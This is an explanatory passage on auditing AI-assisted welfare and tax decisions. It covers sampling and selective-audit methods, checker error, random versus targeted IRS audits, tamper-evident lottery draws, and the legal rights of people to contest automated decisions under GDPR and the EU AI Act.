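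If *m* is the true rate, both bets are fair, and a fair game has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever turning £1 into £40. The auditor rules out *m* as soon as either gambler reaches £40. With two gamblers, the risk of ever ruling out the true rate is at most 2 in 40, or 5%, however often the auditor checks the results. The rates not yet ruled out form the interval.

Lin and colleagues also choose which records to check next, favouring large groups whose records are hard to predict, in proportion to size × √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Under this rule, the invented agency would use about 130 of its 1,500 checks on flagged claims and 1,370 on unflagged ones. The margin on the base rate would shrink from 0.8 to 0.7 points, but the margin on precision would double to about 4 points. An agency therefore has to decide which number matters most before it divides up its checks. Every remaining record must also keep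 some chance of selection, or errors in a neglected group could go unnoticed.

The researchers tested the method on 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, where landowners can earn payments for biodiversity. It typically needed 603 expert checks to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points, while an earlier method that also allowed early stopping needed 4,021. Errors clustered around particular cameras, which made the checks easier to target. An agency whose errors are more scattered should expect a smaller reduction. An agency would also avoid fewer checks if each one took weeks, because many more would be under way by the time the results justified stopping.

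The method can also give more weight to errors with worse consequences. Recording a cow as a lion inflates a biodiversity score far more than confusing two common species does. A benefit agency could weight each error by the money involved, or by the harm to a claimant who should have received more.

### Checking the least certain decisions

An agency can use a sample to measure how many errors go uncaught, but it may also want to limit them. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) propose a method for AI systems that give a confidence score with each suggested decision. An expert checks every decision with a score below a threshold, and a random few of the rest. The method then adjusts the threshold so that the share of the AI's errors that nobody checks settles at a chosen level.

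Suppose the agency will tolerate missing 10% of errors and spot-checks 5% of confident decisions. An error found in a spot check represents about 20 errors, 19 of which went unchecked, so the threshold rises sharply and experts check more decisions. An error found below the threshold is one the system was already sending for review, so the threshold falls slightly. The rise is 170 times as large as the fall. Without spot checks, the agency would have only selective labels and no way of knowing when the AI was confident and wrong.

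Gibbs and colleagues prove that this works even if the confidence scores are poor or the AI system changes over time, though poor scores mean more checking. The gap between the target and the expected share of errors that go unchecked is at most (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the expected number of errors, where η sets how far the threshold moves and γ is the spot-check rate. If η is 0.005 and γ is 5%, then 1/η + 1/γ is 220. With 22,000 errors, the gap is at most 1 percentage point. With the invented agency's 2,000 errors, it is at most 11 points, so the agency could promise only that it would miss no more than 21% of errors. The guarantee is weak where errors are rare, and they suggest a different measure for such cases.

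The guarantee also applies to errors across all claimants, not to each group separately. An agency that missed 10% of errors overall could miss 5% among most claimants and 40% among a small group about whom the AI was confidently wrong. The agency could set a separate threshold for each group, but each threshold would then be based on fewer errors and have a weaker guarantee.

### When the checkers are wrong

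All these methods assume the checker is right. Gibbs and colleagues state this assumption, but it often fails in benefit cases. Suppose the invented agency's checkers are right 90% of the time, like the reviewers in the earlier example. They would report errors in 14.8% of flagged claims and 11.4% of unflagged ones. The agency would conclude that the model's lift was only 1.3 and that 11.6% of all claims were wrong, when the true figure is 2%. A larger sample would narrow the intervals around these estimates but would not correct them.

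An agency that knows how often its checkers are wrong can correct the estimate:

true rate = (observed rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Here *f* is the share of correct claims that checkers wrongly reject, and *s* is the share of wrong claims that they catch. With *f* at 10% and *s* at 90%, an observed rate of 11.6% is corrected to 2%. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in *f*. If the agency believed *f* was 11%, it would arrive at 0.8%.

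Checkers' mistakes can also hide unfairness. DWP counts a flag as correct whenever staff refuse the advance, but a refusal does not prove fraud. For example, staff might refuse 30 of every 100 flagged requests from UK nationals, all 30 of them fraudulent. They might also refuse 29 of every 100 flagged requests from non-UK nationals, including 10 from honest people who could not produce a foreign document in time. The ratio between the two refusal rates would be 0.97, as DWP reported, but the flags would be much less accurate for non-UK nationals. DWP's figures do not show whether anything like this happens.

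Experts who agree on the facts of an overpayment may still disagree about how to classify it. DWP classifies an overpayment as fraud if it suspects that the claimant intended to deceive, and as claimant error if it does not. The National Audit Office has disputed some of these labels since 2018–19. When people misreport income from other benefits, DWP sometimes attributes the error to them even though its own records show what they receive. The auditor thinks such errors should count as the department's. A model trained on DWP's labels could learn to flag claimants for mistakes that DWP staff could have prevented.

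The reference data can be wrong too. When Farahat compared the language model's labels with LinkedIn's own field for remote jobs, 86% of the apparent false positives were remote according to the text of the posting. A person also seemed to judge remote status differently when the salary was visible, though the evidence was only suggestive. Farahat therefore recommends using two readers, giving them a written rule and hiding any information that could sway them.

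The invented agency could have senior staff recheck part of its sample with better evidence, such as payroll records or a conversation with the claimant. They should recheck all 18 errors among the unflagged claims, since each adds 95 wrong claims to the estimate. They should also recheck a random selection of the claims that checkers passed, because otherwise they would correct only the mistakes that made the error rate look too high.

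## Checking people chosen at random

Of the 1,000 unflagged claims that the hypothetical agency checked at random, 982 were correct. Those claimants had to answer questions although nobody suspected them of anything, and they may not think the agency's wish for a good statistic justifies that. Supporters of random checks also argue that choosing people by lottery is fair.

### The case for a lottery

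Random selection gives every claimant the same chance of being checked. If the agency checks 1% of claims at random every year, a claimant has about a 10% chance of at least one check in ten years and a 0.4% chance of two or more. A model, by contrast, can select the same person all ten times. The burden of a check still varies. An employee may only have to send a payslip, while a self-employed cleaner with a dozen customers could spend a weekend on paperwork.

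Random selection also implies nothing about the person selected, but this helps only if she knows how the agency chose her. If the agency sends the same letter to everyone it checks, a claimant chosen at random will probably assume that someone suspects her.

People who learn which facts raise a score can change what they report. The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, keeps its selection methods confidential for this reason, as Elzayn, Smith and colleagues explain in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024). An agency could publish every detail of a lottery except the upcoming random numbers without helping anyone avoid selection. People could still learn to pass the check, for example by keeping a forged tenancy agreement ready. And if the agency promised not to check anyone twice within five years, people it had just checked would know they were safe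 for that period.

### Whether random checks deter

In theory, a small risk of being checked deters very little. Suppose a claimant could gain £500 by hiding some wages, and the agency checks 1 in 95 unflagged claims. Even if a check always exposed the lie and the agency recovered the £500, the penalty would have to exceed £47,000 for the claimant to lose money on average by lying. But people may overestimate the risk or dread exposure, so experiments are a better guide to how much checks deter.

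Zamboni and Litschig (2018) report a randomised experiment in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*. Brazil's federal comptroller chose municipalities to audit by lottery, and a municipality's usual risk of being audited was about 5% a year. In 2009 the comptroller told a randomly chosen group of municipalities that it would audit a quarter of them about a year later. The extra 20 percentage points of risk reduced the share of local procurement processes with irregularities by about 15 percentage points. The researchers found no effect on the quality of basic health care or on compliance with the rules of a cash-transfer programme.

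The effect on procurement is large, but few agencies could threaten ordinary claimants with a 25% risk of audit. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes a Danish experiment in which the tax authority audited a random half of more than 40,000 individual taxpayers and none of the rest. The audits increased the income that people reported themselves the next year, but had no effect on the income that employers and banks reported for them. A benefit agency should therefore expect random checks to deter misreporting mainly where it has to take the claimant's word.

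Both experiments varied the risk of an audit, and neither compared a lottery with the same number of targeted checks. A lottery has the advantage of reaching people who have worked out how to keep their scores low and would otherwise face no risk of an audit. The type of check may matter too. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) note that earlier evaluations mostly concerned random face-to-face audits, whereas by 2023 the IRS conducted about 85% of its audits by post.

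### Random and targeted tax audits in the United States

The IRS has long used both random and targeted audits. Its National Research Program audits a random sample of returns almost line by line, with different sampling rates for different groups of taxpayers. Its other audits, called operational audits, target returns that officials or models flag as likely to be wrong, and many cover only a few items. The IRS uses the random audits to estimate unpaid tax and to train one of its main scoring systems, so that system is not trained on the results of its own past selections.

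Elzayn and colleagues used almost 72,000 random audits to investigate why Black taxpayers faced operational audits so much more often than others. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated each filer's probability of being Black from their name and neighbourhood. They then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. First, they counted a filer with a 70% probability as 70% Black and 30% non-Black, which tends to understate the gap. They also fitted a straight line relating audit rates to the probability of being Black, a method that tends to overstate the gap. North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, supported treating the two results as lower and upper limits on the true gap.

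For tax year 2014, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it did not use race to select them. Most of the gap was among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. Researchers could not explain the gap from operational audits alone, because those cover only returns the IRS had already picked. They used audits of randomly chosen returns to estimate how much tax each group underreported. Among claimants who underreported similar amounts, the IRS still audited Black claimants more often.

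The researchers then simulated other ways of choosing the same number of credit claimants, using the randomly audited returns.

| How the IRS selects credit claimants | Audit rate for Black claimants | Audit rate for other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest true underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest underreporting predicted by a model | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The gap reverses because the main programme for auditing these claimants looks for wrongly claimed credits, not for all unpaid tax. The claimants who underreport the most tend to have business income and hide so much of it that they appear to qualify for the credit. They are disproportionately not Black. Black claimants' returns more often seemed to break the rules on which children a taxpayer may claim. Much of the disparity therefore came from a policy decision about which errors to pursue. Elzayn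 and colleagues also found signs that the prediction model widened the disparity, but confidentiality limited what they could examine.

Changing the target would cost more per audit, because business income is harder to check by post. A face-to-face audit costs $6,418 on average, compared with $564 for one by post, according to Beer and colleagues. The extra revenue can still justify the expense. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (*A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, 2025) estimate that an extra dollar spent auditing the top tenth of earners brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people below the median.

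Random audits also miss errors. The IRS raises its estimate of tax lost to individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion to account for what its examiners overlook, according to *Tax Gap* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO also reports that in a pilot on returns with income above $30 million, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers generally identified different issues from the programme's usual examiners. Elzayn and colleagues expect this weakness to matter less for credit claimants, because the known inaccuracies are concentrated among the highest earners.

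#### The price of choosing at random

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), a joint Stanford–IRS study, measured how much revenue random selection gives up. It treated random audits from 2006 to 2014 as if they covered every taxpayer. In each simulated year, a selection method chose 600 returns from a pool of more than 10,000, and the results became available a year later. The method was also used to estimate the average underreporting in the whole pool. In the table, bias is the average gap between that estimate and the true figure, and spread is the standard deviation across 20 runs.

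| Selection method | Tax found | Audits finding less than $200 | Bias | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7m | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted amounts only | $43.6m | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Highest predicted amounts, with a 10% random share | $41.3m | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5m | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0% |

Pure targeting found more than three times as much tax as a lottery, so an agency that chose everyone at random would lose a lot of revenue. But choosing a tenth of the audits at random reduced revenue by only about 5%, which was within the simulation's margin of error, and cut the bias by a factor of more than 2.5. The remaining bias of 6% arose because the estimate still depended on a model. An estimate from the random audits alone avoided that problem, but it used only about 60 returns a year and had a spread of 37%.

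Adaptive bin sampling, the researchers' own method, selects every return partly at random. A model first predicts how much tax an audit of each return would recover. The method groups returns with similar predictions into bins, picks a bin at random, with better odds for bins with higher predicted amounts, and then picks a return at random from that bin. Every return has a known chance of selection, so the agency can weight the results as it would in any random sample. The resulting estimates are right on average, but a single one can be far off. With a more cautious setting, the method found $40.5 million and the spread of the estimates fell to 24.5%.

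Both random and targeted audits burden honest people. In the simulation, more than half of random audits found nothing worth correcting, as did over a third of audits under the best targeting. The difference is wider in a benefit system where few claims are wrong. If 2% of claims were wrong, the invented agency would check 49 correct claims for every wrong one it found through random checks, compared with about 16 among its flagged claims. This extra burden is a good reason to keep the share of random checks small, but not to drop them.

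#### What the IRS does in 2026

The IRS has cut its random audits. It sampled about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001 and roughly 12,500 to 14,200 a year from 2007 to 2015, but only 4,000 for 2021, the size its officials expected to keep. AI models have shaped the whole research sample since tax year 2020. The IRS first draws 1,500 returns at random from groups that the models help to define, and every return has a chance of being drawn. It then targets the other 2,500 because they seem likely to owe a large amount of extra tax.

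The IRS would need 48 years at 1,500 returns a year to collect as many random audits as Elzayn and colleagues used. The new sample has included fewer than 500 returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit each year, down from more than 2,500, so a repeat of their study would be much less precise. The IRS abandoned its old sampling method before evaluating the new one. By August 2025 it had documented how the new method works, but GAO still listed the IRS's plans for validating the models and evaluating the results as incomplete.

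Operational audits are falling too. Sahadi's *What are your chances of being audited* (2026) reports that the IRS audited 0.3% of filers for tax year 2021. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says* reports that the IRS started 30% fewer audits of individuals in fiscal year 2025 than the year before. Its examination and collection staff shrank from 27,217 in late 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026.

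GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that most of the IRS's AI tools for tax compliance produce a risk score or recommendation, and that an official decides whether to act on it. IRS officials told GAO that fewer audits would leave them with less data to train the tools' models. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* describes an inspector general's review of five AI tools that help the agency choose cases. Two had no documented impact assessment, and four had no record of data-quality tests, although staff said they had checked the data. The IRS promised to complete the assessments by November 2026.

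The IRS planned to publish new estimates of unpaid tax in summer 2026, but they were late, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*.

### Running a draw that others can check

A claimant can't tell from a letter whether the agency chose her at random, and the agency can prove that it did only if it prepares before the draw.

The invented agency would start by listing every claim in payment on a fixed date, including awkward ones such as its own employees' claims. To check that the list is complete, it would compare the number and total value of the claims with that month's payments. It would then give an outside auditor a hash of the file, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single entry.

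Next, the agency writes down the sample size, any groups it will sample separately and the exact program it will use. The program turns a starting number, called a seed, into a sequence of apparently random numbers. Anyone who runs the same program on the same list with the same seed will get the same names.

The seed should come from an event that nobody at the agency controls and that happens after the agency has lodged the list and the method. Colorado's election officials roll 20 ten-sided dice in public to produce the seed for their audits of vote counts. Brazil's comptroller drew the municipalities it would audit alongside the national lottery and invited journalists and political parties to watch. A benefit agency can't show claimants' names to the public, but witnesses can watch the dice and the auditor can rerun the draw in private.

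Once the agency has drawn a claim, staff should not replace it with another, even if the claimant does not reply. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claimants do not reply, and 18 of the 900 who do have wrong claims. The error rate is 1.8% if the other 100 claims are all correct and 11.8% if they are all wrong. Replacing those claimants with people who answer would hide this uncertainty. Staff should try again by phone or visit, and report separately how many people they never reached. Counting a missing reply as an error would inflate the rate and penalise people who never received the agency's letter.

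### How an official could steer a draw

An official who can choose the seed can keep trying new ones until the draw selects a particular enemy. If the agency draws 1 in 95 claims, this will take about 95 attempts on average, which a computer can run in moments. The official then records only the successful seed, and an auditor who reruns the draw will get exactly the names on file. Rerunning the draw is therefore good evidence that it was fair only if the seed came from outside the agency.

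An official could also protect a friend by deleting the friend's claim from the list before the draw. To check, an auditor can pick 100 payments from the bank records and look for each one on the list. If 3% of claims were missing, the auditor would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, but would probably miss a single deleted claim. Comparing the whole list with the payment file would reveal even one missing claim. If the agency takes every 95th claim, someone could protect a friend by moving the claim one line down, so the auditor should also check how staff sorted the list.

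A manager might also steer the sample after the draw, by marking a sensitive case as "unreachable" or closing it without a proper check. The agency should therefore record who removed each case and why, and the auditor should compare removals between offices and reopen a few of the removed cases.

Auditors can also compare the people drawn with the whole pool. If a district has 20% of all claims, a simple random draw of 1,000 should include about 200 from there, give or take 25. A count of 260 or more would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 draws. Auditors can use this test to detect bias against a group, but it provides little evidence about whether any one person was singled out. If the agency drew 1% of 100,000 claimants every year for ten years, about 11 people would be drawn three or more times by chance, and each might reasonably suspect that the agency was targeting them.

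In 2022, *The New York Times* reported that the IRS had picked two former FBI leaders, James Comey and Andrew McCabe, for intensive audits under its National Research Program, which is meant to choose returns at random. President Trump had repeatedly attacked both men, which raised the suspicion that they had been targeted. The IRS sampled about 4,000 returns for tax year 2017, including Comey's, and 8,000 for 2019, including McCabe's. With roughly 150 million returns filed each year, an average filer's chance of selection was about 1 in 37,500 for 2017 and 1 in 19,000 for 2019. The Treasury's inspector general for tax concluded that the selections were random. Investigators had to examine how the IRS made the draw, because the long odds alone couldn't show whether it was fair. An unlikely coincidence is less surprising when it could have involved any of many prominent people than when it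 involves two people named in advance.

### Treating people chosen by lot

An agency has no evidence against claimants it picks at random, so it should begin with checks that take none of their time. Suppose it draws 1,000 claims. If a full check takes each claimant two hours, checking every claim fully would take 2,000 hours of claimants' time. If staff first compare the claims with payroll and rent records, they might clear 700 without contacting anyone. They could then ask the other 300 claimants a single question that takes 15 minutes to answer, and might clear 240 of them, leaving 60 for a full check. Claimants would then spend 195 hours in total.

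Some wrong claims will pass these light checks, so the agency should also fully check a random tenth of the 940 it has cleared. The total still falls to 383 hours, but the error estimate becomes less precise because each error found in those 94 claims represents about ten among the 940.

A claimant whom the agency needs to contact might receive this letter:

> We chose your claim at random. Every claim in payment on 1 May 2026 could have been chosen, and we have no reason to think anything is wrong with yours. Please send us your tenancy agreement by 12 June, or phone us if you can't. We will keep paying you while we check. If we find we have paid you too little, we will pay you the difference.

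The promise to keep paying matters because audits can do harm even when they find nothing. The IRS carried out about two-thirds of its audits of Earned Income Tax Credit claimants in 2014 before paying the refund, according to Elzayn and colleagues, so honest families had to wait for their money. If a claimant chosen by lot does not reply, the agency still has no evidence to justify stopping her payments.

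The agency must never send this letter to someone whom a model has flagged, because its first sentence would be false. A separate office should send it, so that reviewers can judge the documents without knowing whether the claim was flagged or drawn at random. A few claimants will mention the lottery when they phone, but a label on the reviewer's screen would reveal this for far more claims.

If staff find a mistake, the agency should treat it like the same mistake in any other claim, and impose a penalty for dishonesty only if there is evidence of intent. If the claim is correct, staff should close the check and leave the main file unmarked, as they would after clearing a flag. The claim should stay in the next draw. A claimant with a 1% annual chance of selection is unlikely to come up again soon, and exempting her would remove what little deterrence the lottery provides.

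## Notices and reasons that a person can challenge

When a check goes against someone, the agency sends a letter refusing, cutting or reclaiming a benefit. A claimant who thinks the decision is wrong may know only what is in that letter. An output is challengeable if it comes with enough information about its data, reasons and limits for her to show that it is wrong. A polite, readable letter may still lack that information.

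### Two notices about a wrong address

Suppose Joan Price lives alone in Flat 2, 14 Mill Road, and claims help with her rent. The invented agency's matching program compares claims with bank records. It finds an account at "14 Mill Road" that receives a man's salary, and reports that Price lives with another earner. In fact the man lives in Flat 3. The reviewer accepts the match and refuses the claim. A poor notice might read:

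> We have refused your claim. Our checks show that your household circumstances do not match what you told us. You can ask us to reconsider by 10 July 2026.

Price can't tell whether the agency doubts her income, her rent or her identity. She may send payslips, which nobody questioned, and get the same answer again. A good notice would give her something to work with:

> We have refused your claim because we believe another adult with earnings lives with you. Our household rule counts the earnings of every adult in the home. A computer program compared your claim with bank records we received on 20 May 2026. It found another person's account at 14 Mill Road, and your claim gives your address as Flat 2, 14 Mill Road. An officer read the match and your claim form on 3 June and made the decision. Nothing else counted against you. Last year we checked 200 of these matches, chosen at random, and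 24 were wrong. We will change the decision if you show that you live separately from this person. A tenancy agreement or a council tax bill for Flat 2 would be enough. If you have neither, you can phone us and we will ask the council. You have until 10 July 2026 to ask us to reconsider.

Price can now see the mistake in the second paragraph. The notice doesn't name the man, because his bank account is private and she can answer without knowing who he is. Each item in the notice helps with a different kind of error.

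| What the notice gives Price | The mistake it could expose |
|---|---|
| The part the program played | An officer approved the match without reading the claim |
| The data about her, with its source and date | The record is out of date or belongs to someone else |
| The factors that counted | The officer used an irrelevant fact or overlooked a relevant one |
| The rule | The officer had the right facts but the wrong rule |
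| The error rate | The agency treats matches as proof although many are wrong |
| The evidence that would change the result | The agency is asking for something nobody could provide |

About 12 in 100 matches are mistaken, so the agency needs more than a match to refuse a claim, although the error rate doesn't show that Price's own match is wrong. The agency can publish that rate only if it has checked some matches at random.

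Good notices take longer to write. If each took an extra ten minutes, the agency would spend about 123 more hours on the 740 claims that its independent reviewers find against. It would recover some of that time, because an officer who had to type both addresses into the letter would probably notice the missing flat number and not refuse the claim.

### The €10 phone contract

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions about them. But it mentions an explanation of the particular decision only in a recital, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. Recitals do not create rights by themselves. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how much the phrase "meaningful information" requires, in a case against the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22).

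An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated check rated her credit standing as insufficient. Her credit score was good, though, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had given her neither meaningful information nor an adequate reason for withholding it. When she tried to enforce that ruling, a second court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to tell her.

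The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the customer understand which of her personal data it used and how. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, adds that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Sending her the algorithm or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. The judges reasoned from the purpose of the right, which is to let people contest the decision. Price, for example, could study the whole matching program and still not learn that it had linked her to the man in Flat 3.

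Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The court held that a company making this argument must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law may not set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The company therefore no longer decides alone what to keep secret, but *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* notes that consumers still have no direct right to learn how a bureau weights their data.

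### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The phone contract ruling concerns solely automated decisions, but an officer decided Price's claim. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* applies even if a person took the final decision, according to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI. Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems for deciding who gets public benefits, credit or a job. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

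Article 86 does not expressly require the organisation to give the source of the data, the error rate or the evidence that would change the result. It may also not apply to simple tools, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover programs that only follow rules written by people. The program that compared Price's address might therefore not be covered.

The starting date of the right in Article 86 is uncertain. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Amendments that took effect a few days earlier postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. For systems in Annex III, the final text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, moves Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027. The postponement doesn't mention Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, so on a literal reading people have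 had the right since August 2026.

But the right in Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that makes the Annex III systems high-risk is in the postponed part. An organisation could therefore argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers could have explicitly postponed the article. The amended text does not settle this, so people may be unable to rely on the right before then.

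Under the amended Article 111, the Act will apply to a high-risk system already in use before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A bank that leaves an old credit model unchanged might never have to explain it under Article 86.

People also need to know that a system was used before they can ask about it. Article 26(11) requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them. This duty is in the postponed Section 3, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* lists it as subject to a grace period. Section 2, also postponed, requires the companies that build these systems to give the organisations that use them enough information to interpret the results,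 as *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes. Until December 2027, a person with a right to an explanation may not know that a system was involved, and the agency may not understand the system well enough to explain it.

### A score that nobody could recompute

Even a clearly explained calculation can be wrong. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge in Texas considered "value-added" scores, which estimate how much a teacher's pupils improved compared with a statistical model's prediction. The school district used low scores as a reason to dismiss teachers. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with secret software. Teachers received general information about the method, but neither they nor the district could recompute a score.

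The judge observed that a score could be wrong through ordinary errors, such as a typo in the data or a bug in the code, and that teachers had no meaningful way to find out. The district had also told teachers that it could not correct a known mistake in one person's score without rerunning the analysis for everyone, which would cost money and might change all the other scores.

The judge let the teachers' procedural due process claim go to trial and rejected some of their other arguments, but did not rule that the district had violated the Constitution. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores as long as the scores remained unverifiable. The judge took a different approach to trade secrets from the Court of Justice, reasoning that if secret scores were incompatible with due process, the remedy would be to stop using them for dismissals,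 and SAS could keep its software secret.

In the *Loomis* sentencing case, the Wisconsin court was satisfied that the defendant could check his answers to the questionnaire. The Houston judge recognised that the calculation can be faulty even when the answers are correct. The phone contract ruling treats a formula as a poor explanation, which is compatible with the Houston judge's point. Price needs a short notice she can understand, and she also needs the agency to keep the inputs, the program version and the result so that an independent expert could rerun the calculation if she disputed it.

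### Counterfactual explanations

The Court of Justice suggested what computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation, which states a change in the person's data that would have produced a different result. For example, a lender might say, "We would have approved the loan if your income had been £6,000 higher." If a model *f* gives a person with data *x* a score below the threshold *t*, a program searches for data *x*′ as close as possible to *x* for which *f*(*x*′) is at least *t*. Most people can understand the answer, and the company doesn't have to reveal how the model works.

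Several such statements are usually true at once. Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 46, and calculates the score as income in thousands of pounds, plus 4 for each year at the current address, minus 6 for each missed payment. An applicant earns £34,000, has lived at her address for three years and has one missed payment on file. She scores 34 + 12 − 6 = 40. The lender would have approved her if she had earned £6,000 more, lived at her address for another year and a half, or missed no payments.

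If the missed payment belongs to someone with a similar name, only the last statement will alert her to the mistake. The first statement is true, but if the lender sends her that one, she will probably conclude that she needs a better-paid job. Counterfactuals describe how people could get a different result without showing whether the original decision was wrong.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse from contestation. A person seeking recourse accepts that the present decision is sound and wants to change a future one, while a person contesting a past decision wants it revoked. In contestation, the person's interests conflict with the organisation's, because an organisation that can choose among true explanations has a reason to pick one that reveals no mistake.

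The two purposes also call for different statements. A rejected job applicant can't act on being told that the employer would have interviewed her if she were a man, but that statement would be strong evidence of discrimination. Sending every statement of this kind is impractical. A model might still reject someone if the company changed only her race or only her gender, but accept her if it changed both, so a full check has to cover every combination of changes, and five characteristics give 31 combinations.

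To deal with wrong records, Huang and Grote recommend showing people the data on file and asking them to confirm it, which is simpler than any counterfactual. That would have helped Price most. Before the refusal, one question about the other adult at her address could have resolved the problem.

Counterfactuals can be unreliable even for recourse. A lender might tell someone that €5,000 more in savings would have been enough, then refuse her when she returns with €6,000 more, because a complex model does not necessarily treat more savings as better. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* proves that a counterfactual is uninformative if it holds neither for a range of values around the suggested change nor for people similar to the applicant. The paper proposes a card that states these ranges. In one example, the card informs an applicant that the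 promised result holds as long as he increases his savings enough and does not open a checking account.

### Evidence for a review and evidence for a reversal

Huang and Grote distinguish information that is enough to start a review (the triggering standard) from information that is enough to reverse the decision (the overturn standard). They define contestability by the triggering standard, so a person needs to show only a serious possibility of error. Price meets it by pointing out that her claim lists Flat 2 and the bank record doesn't. A council tax bill for Flat 2 would meet the overturn standard. An agency that demands the bill before it will look again leaves the person with the least access to the records to find the evidence.

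Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, show why a counterfactual rarely meets the overturn standard. Suppose a lender refuses a man who earns £30,000 but would approve him at £30,100. He may feel that two such similar applicants deserve the same answer. If he is right, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval at £30,100. Some sharp differences are also justified, as when a lender refuses a 17-year-old and accepts an 18-year-old. The explanation shows at most that the model makes an error somewhere near his case, which is true of most models.

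They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal by the organisation's own standards. The clearest is proof that the organisation got a fact wrong. If Price proves that nobody else lives in her flat, and the agency's rule would then entitle her to payment, the agency can keep refusing her only by rejecting its own rule.

A person can also bring facts that the system never considered. A student whose essay software flags for cheating might produce dated drafts. Freiesleben and his co-authors prove that extra evidence, if used in the best possible way, does not raise the error rate of decisions on average. In practice an agency has no model for how much a set of drafts should count, so a person has to judge.

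Disagreement between equally good models is the most unusual of the three. Suppose a lender trains 100 models on the same data, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point, and all predict about equally well. If 70 would refuse an applicant and 30 would approve her, at least 30 must be wrong about her, whichever answer is right. A lender that picked one of the 100 at random would therefore have at least a 30% chance of deciding wrongly. This assumes that her data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues want organisations to tell people about such disagreement. The disagreement is a strong reason to review a refusal, but it seems a weaker reason to reverse one when most of the models agree with it.

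### A right to test the system

Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025) write in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* that explanations remain passive information if people cannot contest the decision. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes "evidentiary rights" that would let people gather evidence about a system without first filing a lawsuit. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the system. She could then submit up to 50 altered versions of her own case and see how the score changed. The organisation would have to run these tests on the version of the model that made the decision, but could keep the model's inner workings secret.

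In Stewart's example, a hiring tool gives Maria, aged 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. This gives her grounds for an appeal, in which the employer has to justify the difference. Smaller changes, such as a shift of more than 15 percentile points, could also be grounds for appeal. None of these changes would automatically reverse the decision. An organisation might program its test version of the tool to behave better than the real one, as carmakers did with cars in emissions tests, so Stewart proposes surprise inspections and penalties.

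Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal disputes about algorithms from 2012 to 2025. Of the cases that had ended, people who got access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109 (93%), and those who did not won 1 of 11 (9%). Among people with access, the quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference to whether they won. Four people received detailed explanations but no access, and all four lost.

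As Stewart acknowledges, these figures can't show that access helps people win. Lawyers tend to take strong cases, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure in them. One researcher classified every case, and in borderline ones counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. People with such claims probably had better cases to begin with. The group without access is also tiny, and the paper's tables are inconsistent about its size, giving either 11 or 13 finished cases. The fairness argument for access is more convincing, since a person who has to prove an error needs some way to find it.

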